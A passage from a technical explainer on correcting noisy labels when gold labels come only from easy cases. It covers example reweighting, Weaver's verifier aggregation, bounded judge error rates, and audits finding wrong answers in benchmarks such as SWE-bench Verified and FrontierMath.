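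4. Update the model on the weighted batch.

The dot product multiplies the matching components of the two directions and adds the results. If it is positive, a small training step on the case lowers the gold loss. The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

Ren and colleagues tested it on the CIFAR image sets with 40 percent noise. In one test, the wrong labels were random. In the other, they all named a single "background" class, as if annotators had overlooked what was in the picture. The table shows test accuracy in percent:

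| Training | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| No weights, then fine-tuning on gold images | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

Random weights did almost as well as learned ones on CIFAR-10 with random label errors, probably because they kept the network from memorizing wrong labels. Most of the improvement there therefore didn't depend on the gold set. Random weights did much worse on the background test, so that test is better evidence that the method can find wrong labels.

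In another experiment, more relevant to easy gold sets, they trained a network to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s when the training data contained up to 200 times as many 9s. With a balanced gold set of only ten images, the error rate rose by only about 2 percent because the weights shifted training toward the gold set's mix of cases. This is useful if the gold set has the right mix, but an easy gold set would probably shift training toward easy cases.

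### How a correct hard label can get no weight

Take an invented grader with two parameters. The first controls how well it detects arithmetic slips, and the second how well it detects circular arguments. The easy gold solutions contain no circular arguments, so training on them changes only the first parameter, and the gold direction is (1, 0). A mixed gold set might instead have the direction (0.5, 0.5). Three pool cases get these weights before scaling:

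| Pool case | Direction | Weight with easy gold set | Weight with mixed gold set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hard, correct label | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hard, wrong label | (0.2, −1) | 0.2 | 0 |

With the easy gold set, the correct hard label gets no weight because it improves only detection of circular arguments, which the gold set doesn't cover. The wrong hard label gets some weight because training on it slightly improves detection of arithmetic slips, and the damage it does to the second parameter doesn't affect the gold loss.

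After scaling, the three weights are 0.82, 0 and 0.18, and the combined update is (0.77, −0.10). The grader gets better at arithmetic and slightly worse at circular arguments. With equal weights, the update would have been (0.37, 0.03), a small improvement in both. Reweighting therefore makes the grader worse on hard cases than equal weights would have.

Ren and colleagues prove that the gold loss never rises if the steps are small enough and each one uses the whole gold set. The guarantee also holds in this example, but it covers only the kinds of cases in the gold set.

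In a real network, easy and hard cases share many parameters, so a correct hard label would rarely get exactly zero weight. Hase and colleagues found that training a language model on easy examples often gives most of the benefit of training on hard ones. This suggests that the directions can overlap a good deal, in which case correct hard labels would keep some weight. The CIFAR experiments can't show whether this happens because their gold images were a random sample.

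Even a random gold set can cause useful labels to lose weight. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, ran the method on CIFAR with no wrong labels. Its accuracy was 92.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 73.0 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.6 and 80.0 percent for ordinary training. Ren and colleagues saw a smaller drop in their own test and attributed it to the gold set being a subsample with its own bias. An easy gold set is more biased, so the drop would probably be larger.

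### Weights from loss

Many methods weight each example using only its own loss, but in opposite directions. Methods for noisy labels give high-loss examples less weight, assuming their labels are probably wrong, while methods for data with rare classes give them more weight because the model has not yet learned them.

Shu and colleagues use the gold set to choose between these approaches. They train a small network that takes an example's loss as input and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The network is trained so that the weights it assigns reduce the classifier's loss on the gold set. Meta label correction trains its correction network in the same way.

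The learned function's shape depended on the data. As the loss increased, the weight rose when some classes were rare and fell when 40 percent of labels were randomly wrong. On Clothing1M, which has real labeling errors, the weight rose at low losses and fell at high ones. Shu and colleagues interpret this as giving more weight to informative borderline images and less to mislabeled ones. With 7,000 gold images, their method reached 73.7 percent accuracy on Clothing1M, compared with 68.9 percent without correction.

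With 40 percent random errors on CIFAR-100, it reached 67.7 percent, compared with 61.3 percent for Gold Loss Correction. But when the wrong labels named particular similar classes, Gold Loss Correction did better, reaching 62.2 percent compared with 58.6 percent. This makes sense because a transition matrix describes this kind of noise exactly.

When weights depend only on loss, all cases with the same loss get the same weight, which the method raises or lowers according to their average dot product. Suppose that half of the cases with a loss of about 2 are easy with wrong labels, with direction (−0.9, −0.1), and the other half are hard with correct labels, with direction (0, 1). With the easy gold set from the example, the dot products are −0.9 and 0. Their average is −0.45, so both groups lose weight. With the mixed gold set, the dot products are −0.5 and 0.5, which average to zero, so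 neither group's weight changes. Hard gold labels would keep the method from discarding the correct hard labels, but it still couldn't separate them from the wrong easy labels.

### Telling hard cases from mislabeled ones

If a model gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.6 whether the picture shows an unusual dog or an ordinary cat that someone labeled "dog". A strict cutoff on loss therefore excludes many correct labels on hard examples, while a loose one keeps many wrong labels. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) suggests that random human mistakes are probably easy to fix, while errors on examples people find hard seem harder to fix.

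Two other studies from 2025 look at how a model's predictions change during training. Their signals require no gold labels, so an easy gold set can't bias them.

*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) counts the epochs in which the model's prediction for an example disagrees with the given label. Clean easy cases have low counts and mislabeled ones have high counts. Hard cases fall in between because the model's prediction keeps switching between similar classes. The count also varies less from epoch to epoch than the loss. But a hard case with a wrong label would probably fall in between too, so the count is better for finding hard cases than for deciding which of them are mislabeled.

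Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, look at trends in the model's confidence. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with labels from paid online annotators, 40.21 percent of which were wrong. Many correctly labeled dogs had losses as high as those of cats mislabeled "dog". But for the real dogs, the model's confidence in "dog" typically rose faster than its confidence in any other class. For the mislabeled cats, confidence in "cat" rose slightly faster than confidence in "dog".

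Their explanation is that correctly labeled images of one class share patterns, so training on them pushes the network in similar directions, while wrong labels reinforce one another less. Correct labels therefore dominate early in training, and the network's confidence rises fastest for the true class even on mislabeled images. Once the network fits the correct labels, the remaining wrong ones have more influence, and it begins to memorize them.

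To turn this into a selection rule, Pan and colleagues track the gap between the model's confidence in the given label and its confidence in each other class, calculated as the first minus the second. They accept the label if every gap is rising according to the Mann-Kendall test, a statistical test for trends. For example, the gap between "dog" and "cat" for a picture labeled "dog" might be −0.30, −0.25, −0.27, −0.18 and −0.10 over five epochs. The loss stays high because the model gives "cat" the higher probability throughout. But the later gap is higher in nine of the ten pairs of epochs, so the rise is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

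Pan and colleagues report that adding this rule to existing selection methods recovered correct labels that those methods had rejected, and improved accuracy on several benchmarks. The rule assumes that each case is more likely to be given its true label than any other. This holds for a careless supervisor who gets 35 percent of hard yes-or-no cases wrong, but not for the misinformed physics supervisor on problems where the sign convention matters. The physics supervisor's wrong labels also share a pattern, so the model's confidence in them could rise steadily, and the rule would then accept them.

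### Weighting several verifiers

Source weights need much less information than example weights, since a few numbers describe each supervisor. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, June 2025, last revised August 2026) introduces Weaver, which estimates most of these numbers without gold labels. In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 solutions to each question, 33 reward models and language-model judges assess them, and Weaver chooses one.

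Weaver turns each verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject. It assumes that once we know whether a solution is right, one verifier's vote gives no further information about another's. Under this assumption, verifiers agree more often than chance only because they are all tracking correctness. If π is the share of solutions that are right, then for any two verifiers

share both accept − (share first accepts × share second accepts) = π × (1 − π) × J₁ × J₂,

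where J is again the rate at which a verifier accepts right solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The left side requires no gold labels.

Suppose half of the solutions are right, and the left side is 0.12 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.08 for 1 and 3, and 0.06 for 2 and 3. The only positive J's that fit are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for verifiers 1, 2 and 3, respectively. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate then gives its false-positive and false-negative rates. Weaver has many verifiers and imperfect data, so it searches for the rates that come closest to satisfying all such equations.

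The values −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 would fit equally well, because the minus signs cancel in every product. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually assume most verifiers are better than chance. Zhou and colleagues found graders with a negative J on hard verbal-reasoning questions. If most verifiers behaved that way, the method would treat bad verifiers as good ones. Verifiers that make the same mistakes also violate the independence assumption, and they look more accurate than they are.

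Weaver combines the votes with Bayes' rule. An accepting vote multiplies the odds that a solution is right by

(share of right solutions accepted) / (share of wrong solutions accepted),

and a rejecting vote multiplies them by the same ratio for rejections. These multipliers act as the source weights.

Source weights learned from easy cases can reverse a decision on a hard one. Suppose verifier A accepts 95 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones on easy problems, but 65 percent and 35 percent on hard problems. Verifier B accepts 85 percent of correct solutions and 15 percent of wrong ones at both levels. A accepts a hard solution that B rejects, and the solution was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand. The weights from easy cases give it a 77 percent chance of being right, while the correct weights for hard cases give it a 25 percent chance.

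### Results with 1 percent of the questions labeled

Across four question sets, Weaver chose a correct solution 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.4 percent for taking the first solution and 72.2 percent for majority voting. At least one of the 100 solutions was correct for 91.9 percent of the questions.

Weaver still needs gold labels to estimate π and to choose the cutoffs that turn scores into votes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared it with two standard methods that learn the weights directly from gold labels. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

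| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no gold labels | 83.0 | 47.4 | 74.4 |
| Naive Bayes, 1% labeled | 67.4 | 47.2 | 60.2 |
| Logistic regression, 1% labeled | 70.5 | 55.9 | 72.1 |
| Weaver, 1% labeled | 90.4 | 67.1 | 87.0 |
| Weaver, 5% labeled | 92.4 | 72.7 | 90.4 |

One percent is only about five to ten questions, which was too few for the two standard methods. They mostly did worse than majority voting. Weaver did well because it got most of its information about the verifiers from the unlabeled solutions. Labeling more than 5 percent brought no further gain. In another comparison, which varied only the number of labels used for the cutoffs, 1 percent was enough.

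The labeled questions came from the test set, so these results show that a few gold labels can be enough, but they don't show that labels on easy questions would be. Suppose 30 percent of the hard solutions are right, and every verifier accepts 75 percent of the right ones and 25 percent of the wrong ones. If we estimate from the easy gold set that 60 percent are right, the equations give acceptance rates of 59 percent for right solutions and 12 percent for wrong ones. The estimated probability that a solution accepted by one verifier is right is then 88 percent, when the true probability is 56 percent. Weaver would still choose the same solution to each question, since all the verifiers keep equal weights, but its probabilities would be badly wrong as labels.

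An easy gold set could also make Weaver discard its best verifiers. Weaver drops verifiers that accept or reject almost every solution, which raised average accuracy from 79.4 to 85.2 percent in one comparison. Which verifiers it drops depends on the estimated share of correct solutions. When that share is above 80 percent, Weaver drops any verifier that accepts fewer than 20 percent of solutions. If 85 percent of the easy gold solutions are correct but only 15 percent of those in the hard pool are, a perfect verifier would accept only that 15 percent, and Weaver would drop it.

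Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, used Weaver to check room layouts and poster designs. GPT-5.4 wrote small programs to serve as verifiers, and a user labeled about ten randomly chosen layouts. Weaver failed with its own filter, so Zhang and colleagues also tested each program on the labeled layouts and kept those that did well. Weaver then generally beat majority voting, logistic regression and the single best program. But the new filter relies more heavily on the gold labels. If all ten layouts had been obviously right or obviously wrong, it could have kept programs that detect only obvious mistakes.

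### Separate weights for each level of difficulty

In an appendix, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested whether Weaver does better with separate weights for easy and hard questions. They ranked the questions by the ratio of right to wrong solutions, split them into as many as five equal groups, and fitted a separate model to each group. They also searched for the best score cutoff in each group, using labeled data. They did this in two settings, one with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and verifiers no larger than that, and the other with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and verifiers of up to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions for which Weaver chose a right answer:

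| Questions | 8B, one model | 8B, best groups and cutoffs | 70B, one model | 70B, best groups and cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80.0 | 84.3 | 93.4 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 47.1 | 52.7 | 72.4 | 74.1 |
| MMLU, college level | 85.7 | 89.9 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.2 | 72.3 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Average | 70.0 | 74.8 | 87.7 | 88.7 |

The average gain was 4.8 points in the smaller setting and 1 point in the larger one. Giving each reward model its own cutoff raised the averages further, to 77.0 and 89.0 percent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the smaller setting's larger gain partly to verifier quality varying more from question to question. There was also more room for improvement, because at least one solution was right for 97.4 percent of the questions.

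These gains combine the effects of grouping and better cutoffs. In the larger setting, with the cutoffs fixed in advance, grouping alone lowered average accuracy from 85.8 percent with one group to 79.3 percent with five, and accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.4 to 81.2 percent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that more groups helped in the smaller setting, but the table they cite covers only the larger one.

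The agreement equation suggests one reason for the drop. On 61 percent of the MATH-500 questions, at least 90 percent of the larger model's solutions were right, so almost all the solutions in three of the five groups were right. If 95 percent of a group's solutions are right, π × (1 − π) is 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the whole set. The verifiers then agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, which makes their accuracy hard to estimate from their agreement.

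The researchers also used the true labels to decide which questions were hard. The experiment suggests that the best settings differ by difficulty, at least for small models, but it doesn't show that anyone could find those settings without gold labels on hard questions.

Zhou and colleagues sort questions without gold labels by how varied a model's answers are, and this may work here too. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared the number of different answers a model gave to a question with its ratio of right to wrong solutions. In the larger setting, the rank correlation was −0.84 on MATH-500, −0.86 on college-level MMLU and −0.69 on MMLU-Pro, so questions with more varied answers were usually harder for the model. On GPQA Diamond it was only −0.09. Even where the sorting works, Weaver needs the share of right solutions and the score cutoffs for the hard group, and easy gold labels would give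 the wrong values for both.

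## Getting gold labels on hard cases and testing the transfer

The obvious remedy is to check some hard cases, and even a few are informative. Suppose the expert checks 50 randomly chosen hard solutions and finds that the grader got about 35 percent of them wrong. The usual 95 percent interval for the grader's error rate is

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 50),

or roughly 22 to 48 percent. That is imprecise, but it easily rules out the 5 percent rate carried over from easy solutions. If the rate really were 5 percent, the chance of 17 or more errors in 50 would be less than one in a billion.

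Ten labels would often be enough to reveal a high error rate. If the true rate were 35 percent, the expert would find at least three errors in ten solutions about 74 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent of the time if it were 5 percent. Pandit and colleagues' annotators needed two and a half hours per solution. At that pace, ten labels take 25 hours and fifty take 125.

But fifty labels are far too few to correct the grader's marks. Suppose 15 of the 50 solutions are right and 35 are wrong, and the grader errs on about 35 percent of each. The estimate of J is then 0.30, plus or minus 0.29. Using these error rates to correct the grader's marks on 1,000 hard solutions gives an estimate of 30 percent right, plus or minus 45 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Ignoring the grader and counting the 15 right solutions gives 30 percent, plus or minus 13 points.

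Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than such a count, assuming an unlimited supply of weak labels and a large gold set. If the false-positive and false-negative rates are equal, J has to be at least 0.71, even in the most favorable case, where half of the answers are right. At the easy solutions' J of 0.90, the correction is more precise whenever between 6 and 94 percent of the answers are right, but at 0.30 it never is. They also used Chatbot Arena data to place seven judges on this scale, and none was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than the count.

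### When the gold labels are wrong too

These calculations treat the expert's labels as the truth. On hard material she will make mistakes as well. If there are only two possible labels, she and the grader agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, so

share they disagree on = grader's error rate + expert's error rate − 2 × share both get wrong.

Suppose the expert mislabels 10 percent of the hard solutions:

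| Grader's true error rate (%) | Expert's mistakes | Both wrong (%) | Apparent error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | unrelated to the grader's | 3.5 | 38 |
| 35 | all shared with the grader | 10 | 25 |
| 5 | unrelated to the grader's | 0.5 | 14 |

When the grader is bad, expert mistakes unrelated to the grader's have little effect on its measured error rate, which is 38 percent instead of the true 35. Mistakes that both make hide the grader's errors, and the measured rate is too low whenever the grader shares more than half of the expert's mistakes. In the last row, a grader that is equally good on easy and hard solutions appears to have almost three times the error rate on the hard ones, only because the expert makes more mistakes there. More labels of the same quality would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

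A second expert who independently labels some of the same solutions can help measure how often the experts are wrong. If each expert is wrong on 10 percent and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18 percent. But two experts who consult the same source can share its mistakes. Zheng and colleagues gave the annotators of ProcessBench the reference solutions and answers because even doctoral-level experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to approach a problem. This probably improved most labels, but where the reference was wrong, an expert who relied on it could make the same mistake as a grader that compares answers with it.

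In fewer than 1 percent of solutions, mostly to Olympiad-level problems, the experts found no error although the final answer contradicted the reference answer, so some reference answers may have been wrong. The researchers discarded these solutions. Zheng and colleagues also warn that ProcessBench may still contain wrong labels, particularly at the Olympiad level. They say the solutions they discarded for lack of agreement may involve the most challenging problems, possibly beyond the annotators' abilities, which could bias the set. An error rate measured on such a set therefore applies only to hard cases that experts could settle.

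### How often trusted answers have been wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which automatic tests decide whether a model has fixed a bug in real software. OpenAI made it in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they reported.

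They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentions. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features missing from the description. For example, one task describes a single fault, but its tests check the fixes for three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

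FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the new version addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page.

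The numbers in the changelog imply that the original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, the hardest. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 problems (43 percent) in Tiers 1 to 3 and 19 (38 percent) in Tier 4, so errors were no more common in the hardest tier. But it removed 14 percent of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2 percent of the others, perhaps because errors in very hard problems are harder to repair.

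Database-query benchmarks have similar problems. *SALUS* (2026) uses several AI agents to flag wrong answers in benchmarks, and corrects for the agents' mistakes by measuring their error rates on 200 random, hand-labeled tasks from each benchmark. It estimates that 27 percent of the tasks in Spider have annotation errors (95 percent interval, 21 to 33 percent). For BIRD, the estimate was 39 percent (33 to 45) before a November 2025 update and 37 percent (30 to 43) after it. The BIRD intervals overlap so much that the update may have changed very little.

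### Broken items look hard

The SWE-bench figure has to be read differently from the other two because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks are 59 percent of those audited and 16 percent of the full 500, so at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark is flawed, but the audit doesn't establish how much higher the share is. Models also have trouble with tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, so any measure of difficulty based on failure mixes hard items with broken ones.

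*UGMathBench* (2025) is a set of undergraduate math problems, each with several versions that differ in their details. The researchers examined 300 versions of 100 problems that OpenAI's o1-mini had failed at least once. They judged 19 versions (6.3 percent) unsuitable, mostly because of overly complex structure or missing information, compared with an estimated 2.7 percent for the whole benchmark.

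Broken items make up a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are broken and a model fails 90 of them. If it also fails 20 percent of the 900 sound items, a third of its failures are on broken items (90 of 270). If a better model also fails 90 broken items but only 5 percent of the sound ones, two thirds of its failures are on broken items (90 of 135).

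If someone selects hard cases by failure, a third of the resulting gold labels might be wrong. Suppose a grader has a 5 percent error rate at every level of difficulty, and its errors are unrelated to those in the gold labels. It would disagree with 35 percent of the gold labels (5 + 33.3 − 3.3), the same rate the expert found at the start of this section. We therefore can't tell from the disagreement rate alone whether the grader does badly on hard cases or the gold labels are often wrong.

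Rechecking only the disagreements would fix part of this but introduce another bias. In the table's first row, the grader's true error rate is 35 percent and the apparent rate is 38 percent. If perfect reviewers settled every disagreement, the apparent rate would fall to 31.5 percent, because they would never see the 3.5 percent of cases that both got wrong. The reviewers should also label a random sample of the agreements, without seeing the original answers.

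The spread of a model's answers, which Zhou and colleagues used to measure difficulty, avoids some of the mixing because it doesn't depend on the answer key. If models agree with one another but not with the key, the key is worth checking. This can't catch every broken item, because an ambiguous question may still produce scattered answers and look hard.

A broken item can also look easy. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not explicitly ask for, and the software release that introduced it. Apparently the release notes were in its training data. A filter that discards only the items all models fail would keep tasks like these in the gold set.

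### Testing a correction one level up

Once there are gold labels at several levels of difficulty, we can test transfer before relying on it:

1. Sort the gold cases into levels with a measure that doesn't depend on the answer key, such as the level of the exam or contest they come from.
2. Estimate the noise rate from the easiest level only.
3. Predict the noise rate at the next level before looking at its gold labels.
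4. Compare the prediction with the actual rate, add that level to the estimate, and repeat.

The same procedure works for a relabeling model or a set of weights, using accuracy at the next level instead of the noise rate.

Zheng and colleagues' data make a small test of this kind possible. Consider a checker that accepts any solution with the right final answer. On GSM8K, 3.5 percent of such solutions contain a faulty step. We can predict the share for each harder set from the easier ones, either by assuming no change from the set before or by fitting a straight line to all the easier sets:

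| Set | Predicted with no change (%) | Predicted by a straight line (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.5 | – | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 18.8 | 34.1 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 32.2 | 46.9 | 51.8 |

Assuming no change gives predictions that are off by 13 to 20 points every time. The line's predictions are much closer, although the last is 5 points too low, slightly more than the sampling error of about 4 points. Zheng and colleagues found higher rates of faulty reasoning on harder problems for every model, so the rise isn't caused by a change in which models wrote the solutions. But the line arbitrarily treats the four sets as equally spaced in difficulty, and it can't keep rising past 100 percent.

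Passing the test at one level is only weak evidence that the method will work at harder levels. If a grader's error rates at four increasingly hard levels were 5, 5, 5 and 35 percent, the assumption of no change would pass at the second and third levels and then fail badly at the fourth. If researchers try many kinds of curve and keep the one that best predicts the hardest labeled level, that level can no longer serve as an independent test. They would need another, harder level to confirm the chosen curve.

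The test should compare predicted and true error rates at each difficulty level, since their averages can match by accident. If the true rates at three equally common levels are 5, 15 and 25 percent, a predicted rate of 15 percent at every level has the right average but is 10 points off at the first and third levels. False positives and false negatives also need separate curves, since only false negatives clearly rose with difficulty for most of Zhou and colleagues' graders.

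The number of gold labels we need depends on the size of the change we want to detect. To detect a rise from 5 to 35 percent four times out of five, we need about 25 gold labels at each of the two levels. For a rise from 5 to 15 percent, we need about 140 at each level. If each true class has its own curve, we need this many labels for each class.

### When nobody can label the hard cases

If there are no gold labels on hard cases at all, the correction formula can still give a range. The grader in the running example accepts 44 percent of the hard solutions. Suppose we are willing to assume only that its false-positive and false-negative rates there are each between 5 and 40 percent. The lowest possible share of right solutions is

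(0.44 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.05) = 7 percent,

and the highest is

(0.44 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.40) = 71 percent.

This range is very wide, but it includes the true 30 percent, and reporting it is more honest than reporting the 43 percent from the easy rates.

If we assume only that the grader is no better on hard solutions than on easy ones, its error rates have no upper limit, and any share from 0 to 100 percent fits the data. Narrowing that range from the grader's labels requires upper limits on its error rates, which an easy gold set can't supply. By comparison, counting the 50 hard gold labels gave a range of 17 to 43 percent.

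### Putting bounds on a judge's error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, combine such limits with gold labels. They want to know how often a language model's answers are wrong, and their weak supervisor is another model acting as judge. The method has four steps:

1. People label a small random sample of the answers, and the judge labels the same ones.
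2. The judge alone labels a much larger sample.
3. The researchers set a lower and an upper bound on each of the judge's two error rates.
4. A program searches for the share of wrong answers and the two error rates that together make all of these labels most probable. If an error rate strays outside its bounds, the program moves it back to the nearest bound.

The judge-only labels enter the search through the formula

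share rejected = false-negative rate + J × share wrong,

which is the earlier relation between accepted and right answers, rewritten for rejections. (Shen and colleagues call a rejection "positive", so their false-positive rate is the false-negative rate here.)

Without bounds, the method is about as accurate as PPI++, a version of the difference estimator that gives the weak labels more weight the better they correlate with the gold ones. That correlation may be weak on hard cases. With error rates of 35 percent, adding the grader's marks on 1,000 hard solutions to 50 gold labels would improve the estimate about as much as adding four more gold labels. The bounds supply information that the labels lack, which explains why the bounds helped most in Shen and colleagues' simulations when gold labels were few or the judge was poor.

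The researchers also used bounds from another dataset. A small Qwen model classified online comments as toxic or not, Llama 3.1 8B judged its answers, and people had labeled 50 of them. The researchers centered the bounds on the judge's error rates on a different collection of offensive language, and the method still had the lowest error of those compared. But the judge performed about equally well on both datasets. It caught 93.9 percent of the classifier's mistakes on the online comments and 94.8 percent on the other collection, with false alarm rates of 5.3 and 6.3 percent. The experiment shows that bounds can transfer between similar datasets when the judge's error rates are this close, but it doesn't test a gap like the one between 5 and 35 percent.

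Shen and colleagues simulated larger gaps. When they centered narrow bounds far from the true rates, the method could do worse than PPI++. Wider bounds made it more robust but less precise.

Easy gold labels would cause this failure in the running example. Suppose someone uses them to bound both error rates between 0 and 10 percent, then applies the method to 1,000 hard solutions and 50 hard gold labels. The search ends with both rates at 10 percent and an estimate that about 42 percent of the solutions are right. The hard gold labels alone would have given 30 percent, the true figure. The 1,000 marks outweigh those gold labels, and adding more marks would only make the wrong answer look more certain. If an estimated error rate ends at its bound, the bound may be wrong.

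Shen and colleagues suggest taking bounds from calibration experiments, model documentation or past evaluations. For a hard pool, these sources are useful only if they report the judge's errors on cases of similar difficulty, with answers from a similar model. Otherwise the bounds must be wide enough to allow for the judge performing much worse on the hard pool.

A stratified version sorts the cases into groups, for instance by the judge's confidence, and sets bounds for each group, so wide bounds don't have to apply to every case. It then averages the bounds, weighted by group size. Grouping by confidence is risky because a judge with a misconception may be confident on exactly the cases it gets wrong.

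Suppose half of a pool is easy and half is hard. The grader accepts 59 percent of the easy solutions, and its error rates on them are between 0 and 10 percent, so between 54 and 66 percent of them are correct. For the hard half, the wide bounds gave 7 to 71 percent. Between 31 and 68 percent of the whole pool is therefore correct, and the hard half accounts for 32 points of that 37-point range. The 50 hard gold labels narrow the range for the hard half to 17 to 43 percent, which narrows the range for the whole pool to 36 to 54 percent.
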